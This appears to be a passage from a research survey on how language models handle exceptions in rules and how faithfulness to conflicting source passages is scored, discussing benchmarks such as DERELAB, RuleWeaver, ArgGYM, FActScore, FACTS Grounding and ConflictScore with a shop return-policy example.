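DEFREASING, a related 2025 test by Allaway and McKeown, tests models on whether the properties of a kind carry over to its members. According to Kirkpatrick and Sterken, it covers 12 models and five rules of default reasoning. In the 2026 tests by Deveci and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning scored 70.0% on DEFREASING, well below its score on BoardgameQA. The gap may be because BoardgameQA explicitly gives the priority of its rules, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

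### Exceptions that arrive after an answer

A model may learn of an exception only after it has reached a conclusion, for example when a second search returns the passage that states it. In August 2026, *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino) tested this with 900 generated conversations about things with made-up names such as "Kitylu". Each conversation begins with rules and a question. New facts then arrive one at a time, and the model answers yes, no or unknown after each. A program computes the correct answer at every turn.

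The main measure looks at turns where the model had just answered yes. It compares how often the model is right after a fact that supports the yes and after a fact that defeats it:

bias gap = accuracy after support − accuracy after defeat

The table gives this gap in percentage points. In the "default rules" conversations, general rules have exceptions and sources may differ in priority. In the "inheritance" conversations, a property passes down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks it.

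| Model | Reasoning | Default rules | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | no | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | no | 9 | 25 |

With default rules, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5% of the defeating facts. Reasoning nearly removed the gap for Qwen3-32B, but GPT-5-mini still had a large gap despite reasoning. After each fact, the models also had to say whether it strengthened or weakened the case for answering yes. GPT-5-mini often recognised an exception without applying it. It correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening but gave the right new answer only 20.3% of the time.

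Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. That label may be too specific, because the right answer after a supporting fact is always yes, so a model that tended to answer yes would show the same gap. A wrong answer can also be "unknown". GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of the conversations where the right answer changed, so it can't have answered yes every time. Question order also affected the gap, which grew from 67 to 82 points for Qwen3-32B without reasoning when the question about strengthening or weakening came first.

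Some models made the opposite mistake and changed their answers in response to irrelevant facts about a different branch of the family tree. Llama 3.1 8B did this for 36% of these facts, compared with under 1% for GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied longer chains and gave the name "exception chain collapse" to a model's failure to follow them. Their most revealing cases use an invented law about spacecraft crews:

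1. Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot licence.
2. People aged 60 or over are exempt from rule 1.
3. The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
4. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt from rule 1, whatever their age or mission.

Let R mean that the applicant meets rule 1, A that they are 60 or over, O that the mission is orbital, and V that they have at least 1,000 hours. The applicant passes this part of the law if

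R ∨ (A ∧ ¬O) ∨ V

where ∨ means "or". Take an applicant aged 59 with exactly 1,000 hours and no licence. R is false because there is no licence. A is false because 59 is below 60, so it doesn't matter whether the mission is orbital. V is true because 1,000 hours is enough. The applicant therefore passes.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly rejected this applicant in all three runs, and GPT-5-mini did so in two of three. GPT-5.4 was right every time. Simpson and colleagues think that models tie the exemption for experienced pilots to the one for age. The reply format put the verdict before the explanation, so no chain of thought preceded the verdict unless the model used hidden reasoning.

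#### Error rates by model and depth

The table gives the percentage of cases each model got wrong. The two-level rules are the English-language requirements for British citizenship, the three-level rules are the spacecraft law, and the five-level rules are an insurance policy for building projects. A dash means there was no test.

| Model | Two levels, March | Three levels, March | Three levels, April | Five levels, March | Five levels, April |
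|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 10.3 | 1.5 | – | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 8.8 | 11.8 | – | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | – | 3.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.3 | 25.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-mini | – | – | – | 20.7 | 12.2 |

Strong models had no trouble with rules that had two levels. Beyond two levels, depth alone predicts errors poorly, since Sonnet made more errors on the three-level law than on the five-level policy. In every error in March, a model wrongly denied something, such as a certificate or an insurance claim.

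In March, Opus 4.6 failed seven spacecraft cases and was wrong in all 70 runs, ten per case. In April, the model with the same name failed only one case in the whole set. Simpson and colleagues attribute such changes to unannounced updates by the developers. They may well be right, but a difference in the set-up is hard to rule out, because they have had to correct one earlier result because of a fault in their test program and withdraw another that they couldn't reproduce.

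#### Over-correction

Simpson and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains. With this prompt, Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected four spacecraft applicants instead of seven, but it wrongly accepted 20 instead of none, and its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 64.7%. The applicants it wrongly accepted included people with 499 hours and people over 60 on orbital missions. GPT-5.4 made only one error with the same prompt. Warning a model about missed exceptions can evidently cause it to over-apply them, though this result comes from one prompt, and the model has changed since.

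#### Harder cases and the answer key

The models scored similarly on 20 harder insurance cases added in April. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at a low reasoning setting and 19 at its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Opus 4.7 got 18.

All three of these imperfect results include the same case, in which someone damaged sound property to reach a defective part on a £200 million project. The policy excludes such damage but restores cover for it on projects of £100 million or more. The claim still fails under the answer key because the damage was not a consequence of the defect's failure, which an earlier condition requires. The policy's commentary describes this gap, but damage done to reach a defect is seldom a consequence of the failure, so the models' reading isn't absurd.

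The three researchers wrote the cases themselves. One is an immigration solicitor who handled the citizenship rules, but the researcher who wrote the insurance cases is not a lawyer, and no insurance specialist has checked those cases. All three work for Aethis, the company that develops the rule engine the study compares with the models. The engine matched the answer key in every case, as expected, because the key is the researchers' own encoding of the rules. The cases and results are public, so others can check the models' errors.

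### Finding and applying rules in a long scenario

So far, the model has had only a few rules, nearly all of them relevant, but a real policy has many more. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) presents a test that is far harder than its introductory example, a refund policy much like the shop's, in which opened items are not refundable but defective ones are.

#### Construction

The researchers had a model extract 11,145 simple if-then rules from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, then narrowed these to 200. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made each rule more complicated in five rounds. The first four rounds made moderate changes, such as adding a condition or reversing the outcome. The fifth produced four versions of the rule, one of which had an exception. The average rule grew from 18 words to 71.

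The same model wrote 96 scenarios, averaging 753 words each. Each depends on five of the complex rules, and the conclusion from one rule often feeds into the next. The scenarios include the facts that trigger the rules but don't quote the rules. Other model calls checked the scenarios for gaps and giveaways, and people inspected the results.

In the main test, a model receives a scenario, a question and a pool of 200 rules, about 14,000 words in all, and has to answer and cite the rules it used. The researchers switched reasoning off wherever they could for the 11 models, and set Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning to low.

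#### Scoring

The test yields three scores. Let G be the set of relevant rules, C the set of rules that the model cites, and A the cited rules that it applies correctly. Then

rule recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|

rule precision = |A| / |C|

where the bars mean "the number of rules in". Suppose a customer asks about faulty opened earphones, so that P1, P2 and P3 are relevant. If the assistant cites only P1 and P2, and applies P1 correctly but P2 wrongly, its recall is two thirds and its precision one half.

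The third score grades the whole answer on nine criteria worth 100 points together:

rubric score = Σ wᵢbᵢ

Here wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and bᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the judge. For the five models checked, its total scores had correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 with human scores. Two human graders agreed with each other more closely, at 0.94 to 0.98.

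#### Results

GPT-5.5 had the highest rubric score, 53.8, when all five rules came from one kind of document. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 50.3 when the rules came from several kinds. There were only 48 scenarios of each type, so the difference between these two models could be due to chance.

Models added no outside facts in 91.3% of answers, but handled exceptions and conflicts correctly in only 30.4%. A grader who checked only for invented material would therefore have passed most of these answers. The lowest score, 14.2%, was for following the expected chain of steps, though an answer that skips a step may fail this criterion even if its conclusion is right. Only 36.3% of answers reached a correct and consistent conclusion.

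Yu and colleagues also measured how often models correctly applied rules with each kind of change. The figures are averages over the 11 models.

| Change | Effect on the rule | Applied correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Adds a case with its own outcome, which takes priority | 42.7 |
| Ironclad | Adds a requirement that nothing can override | 40.6 |
| Abstract | Adds a broader or vaguer term | 39.7 |
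| Additive | Adds a further condition or duty | 36.7 |
| Negate | Reverses the condition, the outcome or both | 35.7 |
| Exception | Adds a case where the rule does not apply | 34.6 |

Models score lowest on exceptions, and Yu and colleagues conclude that models are especially brittle with them. The evidence for this is thin. Exceptions score only two percentage points below extra conditions, and the scenarios use just 82 rules with an exception, so one point is less than one rule per model. Models did best on what the study calls conflicts, which are also exceptions in the sense used here because the added case overrides the general rule and leaves it in force elsewhere. An exception may be easier to apply when the rule also states what happens instead.

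#### Special-case questions

Questions about special cases were surprisingly among the easiest, with an average rubric score of 43.5, while questions about which rule takes priority averaged 28.4. The two findings about exceptions come from different scores, so they don't contradict each other.

The 34.6% is scored rule by rule, and a model gets credit only if it both cites the rule and applies it correctly. The 43.5 is a score out of 100 for a whole answer, with only 12 points for handling exceptions and conflicts. An answer can earn 21 points for understanding the question, citing rules in the right format and adding no outside facts.

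The question type is also a poor guide to the type of rule, because the generator drew the five rules first and chose the question type separately. A special-case question may not involve a rule with an exception, and such rules appear under every question type. A question about a special circumstance probably also alerts the model to look for one. The average isn't very stable, because there are only 15 special-case questions and scores ranged from 27.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 60.7 for GPT-5.5.

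#### Where the answers went wrong

In 72.2% of answers, the model did not cite all five relevant rules. Among the answers that cited all five, 65.6% misapplied at least one rule, and 57.0% failed on exceptions and conflicts.

Giving the models only the five relevant rules separates these problems more directly. MiniMax-M2.7 then cited 84.8% of them, up from 58.5% with the full pool, but its rubric score rose only from 25.4 to 40.5. A better search would help this model, but it would still miss most of the points it misses now.

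In one example, a model applied an exception backwards. Under the rule, unpaid fees accrue interest unless a written agreement to delay payment is in effect. The scenario contains only an email promising a draft of such an agreement, so the fees accrue interest. The model correctly identified that there was no written agreement but concluded that the fees did not accrue interest.

Scores were lower in scenarios with longer chains of dependent rules. The average was 68.1 where the longest chain had two steps, 40.0 where it had three, and 31.2 where it had four. In one failure, the model correctly found that a corrected disclosure made further notification unnecessary, but ignored this finding when it applied later rules that depended on it. Across the scenarios, the rank correlation between chain length and score was only −0.29, a weaker link than the averages suggest.

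It is unclear how much full reasoning would help, because the models could include explanations in their answers but mostly couldn't work through the rules before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could reason a little beforehand, scored only 31.8 and 27.8 on the two halves of the test.

### Reasoning and late-2026 models

*ArgGYM*, from September 2026, gives the best evidence on reasoning. It tested 18 models at various reasoning settings on 1,440 problems across twelve tasks. The problems are networks of symbolic rules, with no story to interpret. In six tasks the model analyses a network, for instance by working out which claims hold or what defeats a given claim. In the other six it changes the network, for example so that a claim no longer holds. A program computes the right answers or runs the proposed changes to see if they work.

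The table shows the percentage of problems that a model solved completely.

| Model | Least reasoning tested | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.5 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.3 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 31.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 28.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.4 | 29.0 |

More reasoning generally helped, unlike with the older models that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested. One exception was a task that limits how many changes an answer may make, where Qwen3.8 27B scored 50.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 11.7% at its highest.

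Models often got most of a problem right but not all of it. When Qwen3.5 27B had to give the status of several claims, it solved 72.5% of the problems in the five simplest levels and 10.0% in the five most complex. Its partial-credit score fell much less, from 95.1 to 84.5. Errors were more concentrated in particular problems than they would be if they were independent, so an accumulation of small, independent slips doesn't fully explain this pattern. On this task, the claims it got wrong tended to have longer derivations or no settled status.

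In the task closest to the returns desk, the model must explain why a claim fails and identify what defeats it. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved only 57.5% of these problems even at its highest reasoning setting. On the ten harder levels, it solved exactly half at every reasoning setting. Half of the problems use the convention that an argument is as strong as its last defeasible step, and the other half use the convention that it is as strong as its weakest step. The score of exactly half suggests that the model consistently misread one of these conventions, in which case it understands exceptions better than 57.5% implies.

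Further training on such problems raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on new problems from 20.4% to 53.3%. Its score rose by 55.6 points on tasks that require changes to a network, but by only 10.2 points on analysis tasks. Its score on DEFREASING didn't change, and on another test it still almost never revised an earlier conclusion when new evidence required it.

Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. In Wu and Xiao's experiments, GPT-6-astra followed stated definitions almost perfectly, but none of these studies tested it on exceptions. It is therefore still unknown how well the strongest current models handle a long policy with many exceptions when they have time to reason.

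## How faithfulness is scored against several passages

For most faithfulness scores, a grader splits the answer into claims, checks each claim against the passages, and reports the share that the passages support. This works well when the passages agree, but when they conflict or contain exceptions, an answer can get full marks for a claim that one passage supports and another rules out.

### The share of supported claims

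The current procedure comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which asked models for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check them against Wikipedia. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so the annotators checked "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, instead of whole sentences. Biographies contained 26 to 41 atomic facts on average, depending on the model.

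If A is the set of claims in an answer and C is the source, the answer's score is

f = (number of claims in A that C supports) / |A|

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the questions it answers, so refusals don't count. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and the search-based Perplexity AI 71.5%. Both were early-2023 systems that didn't reason before answering, so the figures are out of date.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in C don't conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there. They warn that the score does not apply to a source whose texts often conflict. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, makes the same three assumptions. The assumptions sometimes fail even on Wikipedia. Of 30 unsupported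 claims that Min and colleagues examined, one came from an article that contradicted itself about how many awards a filmmaker had won for a film.

The shop's policy violates the assumption about conflict. If one supporting passage is enough, "You can return the kettle on day 20" scores 1/1, or 100%, because P1 supports it, and the opposite answer also scores 100% because P4 supports it.

Other versions of the procedure could give a different result. In the automatic version of FActScore, a judge model read several retrieved passages together and marked each claim true or false. A judge that used P4 might reject the claim. But the method doesn't specify what the judge should do when passages disagree, so the score for the kettle answer depends on which passage the judge happens to rely on.

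The supported share also does not measure omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. One high-scoring biography of Mary I of England says that she was excluded from the succession and later became queen, but does not explain how she returned to the line of succession. Yu and colleagues' rule recall would penalize an answer that left out P2.

Splitting an answer into claims can distort it. "You can return anything within 30 days except opened earphones" might become "You can return anything within 30 days" and "You can't return opened earphones." The answer never made the first claim without the exception. A grader who checks the two claims separately can't tell whether the answer connected the exception to its rule.

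### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding is a widely used test of whether answers keep to a document. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. A single unsupported claim fails the whole answer, which is stricter than scoring the share of claims that are supported. In the version that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge every answer. Answers that don't address the request also count as failures, and the score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

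Gemini 2.5 Pro led that version with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). All four models can reason before answering. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.2% by 25 March 2026, but didn't give the model's reasoning setting. That ranking is now more than eight months old.

We can learn little from these scores about how models handle conflicts or exceptions. Each prompt comes with one document or one set of reviews, and the prompt writers were told to avoid tasks that need logical reasoning. The judges' labels aren't designed for conflicts either. In a prompt that *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* used with two of its three judges in January 2025, the judge gives each sentence a single label: supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not in need of evidence. If P1 and P4 were in the same document,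 the kettle answer would deserve two of these labels. The judge is told to choose "unsupported" unless the evidence is indisputable, so a careful judge would probably fail the answer, but one that considered only P1 would pass it.

### ConflictScore

ConflictScore, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, keeps the separate label for each pairing of a claim with a document. For each claim, D⁺ is the set of documents that support it and D⁻ the set that contradict it. Two measures follow:

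CS-C = (number of claims for which D⁺ and D⁻ both have members) / (number of claims)

CS-R = the average over all claims of |D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

CS-C is the share of claims on which the documents disagree. CS-R also accounts for how evenly the documents split, so a claim with one document on each side counts more than a claim with nine in favour and one against. Lower is better for both.

The table applies them to three answers about returning the unopened kettle on day 20. P2 and P3 are irrelevant throughout.

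| Answer | Supported share | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You can return the kettle on day 20." | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| "You could have returned the kettle on day 10, and you can still return it on day 20." | 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "Our pages disagree, since one allows 30 days and the other only 14." | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The plain answer "you can" makes one claim, which P1 supports and P4 contradicts, so its CS-R is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The answer about both days adds a claim that P1 and P4 both support. That claim's ratio is 0, so the average falls to 0.25. The answer that reports the disagreement counts here as one claim. P1 and P4 each support half of it, and partial support counts as support, so no passage contradicts it and its CS-R is 0.

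ConflictScore distinguishes the honest answer from the flat "you can", which the supported share could not do. But the answer about both days omits the conflict as completely as the flat one does, and its penalty is half as large because it adds an uncontroversial claim. A long answer can therefore receive only a small penalty for a serious one-sided claim if it also makes many harmless ones.

#### Detecting conflicts

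Before using the measures, Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge model could tell if a claim had documents on both sides. They assembled ConflictBench from existing datasets, with 1,280 conflicting cases and 1,013 others. The usual summary of such a test is the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of reported conflicts that are real and R (recall) is the share of real conflicts that the judge reports. Gemini-3.5-Flash had a precision of 0.98, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.94. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within a hundredth of that F1. Liu and colleagues don't report the judges' reasoning settings.

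Precision was high partly because many of the cases without conflict were easy. In most of the datasets, these cases consisted of a claim, one document that supports it, and two random documents about other questions. A judge will rarely label a page about the University of Warsaw as contradicting a claim about surfing. Search results for a real question are all on roughly the same subject, as are the documents in only 79 of the conflict-free cases, which come from the dataset of disputed questions. On those 79, Gemini was right 84% of the time, GPT-5.4-mini 86% and Claude Haiku 71%. In ordinary use, false alarms would probably be much more common than the overall precision suggests.

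#### Reports on disputed subjects

Liu and colleagues then scored longer texts. They asked three models for a three-paragraph report on each of 100 disputed questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, based on documents that disagreed. One prompt only asked for the report. A "balanced" prompt added advice to be cautious and consider all perspectives. The most detailed prompt told the model to hedge where the evidence was uncertain, attribute information to its sources and point out conflicts. The table gives CS-C as a percentage.

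| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

Whatever the prompt, about half the claims had both supporting and contradicting documents. Liu and colleagues tentatively infer that prompting alone does little to make models acknowledge conflict.

CS-R was between 0.14 and 0.19 in these tests. If few claims had only contradicting documents, about 28% to 33% of the relevant documents disagreed with a typical conflicting claim. So the reports mostly stated what the majority of their documents supported. That is a milder fault than picking a side at random, although the reader still doesn't learn that some documents disagreed.

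The flat scores may also come partly from the measure, a possibility Liu and colleagues raise. Detailed instructions to attribute information can lead a model to write a series of short statements about what each source reports, and ConflictScore can count each one as one-sided. Without human ratings of the same reports, we can't tell whether the detailed prompt failed to improve the reports or improved them in a way that CS-C doesn't measure.

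#### Feeding the conflicts back

The labels can also serve as feedback. Liu and colleagues tested this on the two-option version of *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions that people and models may answer with common misconceptions. Each model answered with ten Google results in its input. The same model then labelled its answer against the results, received the conflicts it had found, and answered again. As a control, they prompted the models to use the evidence carefully without giving them this feedback. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

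| Model | Search results only | Control prompt | Conflict feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

Feedback raised the scores of all four models by 0.8 to 2.2 points over the control. On questions where it had found conflicts, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini corrected 16 of 43 wrong answers and changed 8 of 207 right ones to wrong. But the control prompt gave the model only one attempt, so part of the gain could come from a second look at the question rather than from the conflicts.

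*TruthfulQA* measures factual accuracy, which can differ from faithfulness to the supplied passages. In one of the spoiled answers, a model asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore first said, correctly, that only importing and selling it are. Several search results stated that chewing it is illegal too. After the feedback, the model cited those results and changed its answer to match them, which arguably made the answer more faithful to the passages but less accurate.

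### Limits of ConflictScore

#### Claims without support

Suppose the assistant's answer is "You can return the kettle on day 40." No passage supports this, and P4 contradicts it. Because D⁺ is empty, the claim doesn't count as conflicting and CS-C is 0, the same as for a perfect answer. The error does show up in CS-R, which is 1, the worst possible value.

Neither measure flags the claim "The shop wraps gifts." All four passages are irrelevant to it, so CS-C is 0 and the fraction in CS-R is 0/0, which the written definition doesn't cover. ConflictScore can therefore only supplement the supported share, which is 0 for both of these claims.

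#### Answers that attribute each claim

A good reply about the kettle might include the sentences "One page allows returns for 30 days" and "An undated help page allows 14 days." If the judge model reads these as claims about the actual return period, P1 supports the first and contradicts the second, while P4 does the reverse. CS-C is then 1 and CS-R is 0.5, the same as for the unqualified "you can". If the judge instead reads them as claims about what each page allows, it would find no contradiction, because P4 is compatible with another page allowing 30 days, and both scores would be 0.

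The penalty also depends on where the splitter divides the text. If one claim contains both periods, partial support lowers the scores to 0. Liu and colleagues suggest merging related statements before scoring, which should help, but the result then depends on how well a model merges them. Cattan and colleagues avoid the problem by grading the whole answer against the kind of answer that the conflict calls for.

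#### Equal weight and page boundaries

CS-R gives all documents equal weight. If nine pages gave a 30-day return window and only P4 gave 14 days, CS-R would be 0.1 for "you can return it on day 20" and 0.9 for "you can't". Liu and colleagues had a model assess how trustworthy the documents were before the second attempt on *TruthfulQA*. This raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 85.03% to 85.19%, a gain of about one question.

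The scores also depend on how the text is divided into documents. Each document gets one label per claim, so it can't count as both supporting and contradicting that claim. If the shop put P1 and P4 on one page, the kettle answer could no longer count as conflicting, even though the text and the customer's problem would be the same.

#### Exceptions counted as conflicts

Liu and colleagues introduce their measure with the question "Should we all get vaccinated?" Some documents recommend vaccination for everyone, and others mention an exception for people with severe allergies. An answer that states the recommendation and the exception in one claim scores well because every document partially supports it.

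But the customer with the earphones asked about one case and needs a yes or a no. Here are the scores for both answers on day 10.

| Claim | Correct? | D⁺ | D⁻ | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can return opened earphones that work | no | P1, P4 | P2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| You can't return opened earphones that work | yes | P2 | P1, P4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| You can return opened earphones that are faulty | yes | P1, P3, P4 | P2 | 1 | 0.25 |
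| You can't return opened earphones that are faulty | no | P2 | P1, P3, P4 | 1 | 0.75 |

CS-C is 1 for all four claims, so it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. CS-R gives the better score to the wrong answer for the working earphones, because two general passages outnumber the one that makes the exception. It gives the better score to the right answer for the faulty pair, but again only because of the number of passages on each side. If the shop repeated P2 on three more pages, the right answer about faulty earphones would score worse than the wrong one.

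This happens because labels for single passages don't show which passage takes priority. A judge that saw all the passages together could apply the exceptions. It would also take much less time, since Claude Haiku 4.5 needed about six hours to label every pair for the 2,293 cases. But Liu and colleagues warn that models given all the documents at once tend to merge or overlook contradictory details. For a policy with ranked rules, one could instead work out the right answer from the rules and use ConflictScore only for passages that have no ranking.

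### Changing the premises

Another way to test faithfulness is to leave the question alone and change the passages. The tester adds or removes one exception, works out the right answer before and after, and checks that the model's answer changes when it should and only then. The shop's policy gives these pairs:

| Change | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove P2 | Opened, working earphones, day 10 | no | yes |
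| Remove P2 | Unopened kettle, day 10 | yes | yes |
| Remove P3 | Opened, faulty earphones, day 10 | yes | no |
| Remove P3 | Opened, working earphones, day 10 | no | no |
| Remove P4 | Unopened kettle, day 20 | unsettled | yes |

A model that refuses returns of opened earphones because most shops do would get the working pair right while P2 is in the policy, but wrong once P2 is removed. Ordinary scoring can't distinguish this model from one that read P2. Adding an exception nobody would expect, such as a ban on returning blue kettles, also tests whether a model follows the policy, since one that relied on what most shops do would allow the return.

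The update rate is the share of pairs with different right answers in which the model gets both versions right. The stability rate is the same share for pairs whose right answer stays the same. Both rates are needed because a model that ignored the passages could have a perfect stability rate, but its update rate would be zero. The FaithGap also uses pairs of documents that differ in one claim, but the right response in those pairs is always to report what the document states.

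The grader only has to compare a short answer with the key. It doesn't need to split the answer into claims or have labels for individual passages. But someone has to apply the rules correctly to make the key, and the method doesn't check the rest of a long answer.

#### Published tests

*Jev-Guard* (October 2026) reports a test of almost exactly this design. Its model checks whether an AI agent's actions comply with a written policy. The researchers edited rules on five subjects, such as who may receive data and how long a system may keep it, without retraining the model. The edits should have changed the correct label in 30 cases and left it the same in 30 controls. When the model had to choose between "compliant" and "violation", it labelled 21 of the 30 changed cases correctly under both the original and the edited rules, an update rate of 70%. It was right on all 30 controls.

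Six of the model's nine failures involved one rule. When the researchers shortened the limit for keeping data from 90 days to 30, the model still answered "compliant" in all six affected cases. A separate safe-or-unsafe output of the same model changed correctly in those cases, so some part of the model evidently used the new limit. The shop would face the same risk if it shortened P1 from 30 days to 14. With six cases per rule, the result is better evidence that such failures happen than of how common they are.

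The 2024 dataset Belief-R, from *Belief Revision* (2024), adds a premise instead of editing one. Suppose a model reads "If customers have a receipt, they get a refund" and "This customer has a receipt", and concludes that the customer gets a refund. A third premise then arrives:

- "If the shop is open, customers get a refund" suggests a further requirement, so the model should no longer be certain.
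- "If customers have a bank statement, they get a refund" suggests an alternative to the receipt, so the conclusion should stand.

The examples are adapted to the shop. Both additions have the same logical form, so a reader needs general knowledge about shops and receipts to tell that one is a requirement and the other an alternative. The dataset therefore tests whether a model revises its beliefs sensibly more than whether it is faithful, since a faithful model would not use outside knowledge to fill such gaps. The conversations constructed by Sadhu and colleagues, in which facts arrive one by one and a program computes the right answer after each, are closer to the shop's case.

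#### Side effects of an edit

An answer can also change because the wording or formatting changed, even when every rule is still there. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) uses two sets of edits to account for this. One set damages a paper's reasoning, for instance by making a conclusion no longer match the results. The other changes only formatting or language, to measure how much a model's review shifts when the reasoning stays the same. A test of the shop's assistant could likewise reword P2 without changing its meaning.

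Removing a rule may have wider effects than adding one. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) had language models write network software from a list of rules and then tested the software against attacks. After the rule on overlapping data was removed, attacks it should block succeeded in 4 of 76 tests, up from 0 of 84. Successes for an attack covered by a different rule, still in the list, rose from 3 of 42 to 6 of 39. The researchers conclude that removing a rule weakened the whole program, whereas adding one changed only the check it named. The counts are so small that chance could explain much of this, but the result is still a reason to include control questions about kettles when removing a rule about earphones.

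### Reliability of labels and judge models

A judge model's errors affect every score that relies on it. Cheng and colleagues compared the two current FACTS judges with human ratings of 320 answers, 252 rated as grounded in the document and 68 as not. The counts below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers it passed (of 68) | Grounded answers it failed (of 252) |
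|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 69 |

Gemini agreed with the human rating 75.9% of the time and GPT-5 71.6%. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed 78.8% of the time but caught no ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by a better measure, the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers. That average is about 65 out of 100 for both judges, but the F1 for ungrounded answers alone is only 46 for Gemini and 50 for GPT-5.

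At these error rates, a model whose answers were all grounded would score about 78%, barely above GPT-5.2's 76.2% on the leaderboard, and a model whose answers were never grounded would score about 42%. The rates can't apply exactly to the leaderboard, because o4-mini scored 29.3%, well below that, and disqualified answers explain at most part of the difference. Still, a score of 76% doesn't mean that about a quarter of the answers were unfaithful.

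Judges may also favour their own answers. In the January 2025 version, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than other models' outputs. The current judges come from the same two companies as the models at the top of the table, and the published results don't show how much that affects the scores.

The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. In that same version, GPT-4o passed 94% of ungrounded answers when it gave one verdict on the whole answer, and 32% when it labelled each sentence. Splitting an answer evidently makes a judge stricter overall, since GPT-4o also wrongly failed 17% of grounded answers when it labelled each sentence, up from 1% with a single verdict.

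A judge can get the average right while making many individual mistakes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Min and colleagues found this in 2023 with judges that answered "true" or "false" without reasoning. ChatGPT judged single claims more accurately than a method based on the smaller Llama model, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones. It rated 65.1% of the claims in biographies it had written as supported, while the human figure was 58.3%. The Llama method's figure was 58.7%. That method would be adequate for ranking models, but someone checking whether a particular sentence about earphones is safe to send needs the better judge of single claims.

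#### Faulty labels in ConflictBench

Human labels and stored answers contain errors too. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the roughly 150 ConflictBench cases in which Gemini-3.5-Flash disagreed with the stored label:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The stored label was wrong or out of date | 28 |
| The document contradicted itself | 11 |
| The model drew the wrong inference | 6 |
| The document concerned a different thing, or an unclear one | 5 |

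More than half of the apparent errors were therefore faults in the benchmark. If the same proportion holds for the rest, Gemini's true accuracy is about 97% rather than 93%. That estimate is probably too high, because the audit covered only disagreements and so missed any cases where the model and the label were wrong in the same way.

Some cases are hard to score. One passage lists sports that applied to join the Olympics in 2008, and the claim is that surfing is going to be added. The stored label was "support" and Gemini's was "contradict". The researchers judged the stored label wrong, but the excerpt they print doesn't mention surfing, so "irrelevant" seems better than either. In another case, entity substitution had replaced "Poole Harbour" with a sprinter's name, producing the sentence "Brownsea Island lies in Christine Ohuruogu". Gemini labelled this as support for the claim that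 the island is in Poole Harbour. That counted as an error, though a person might well have assumed a misprint and chosen the same label.

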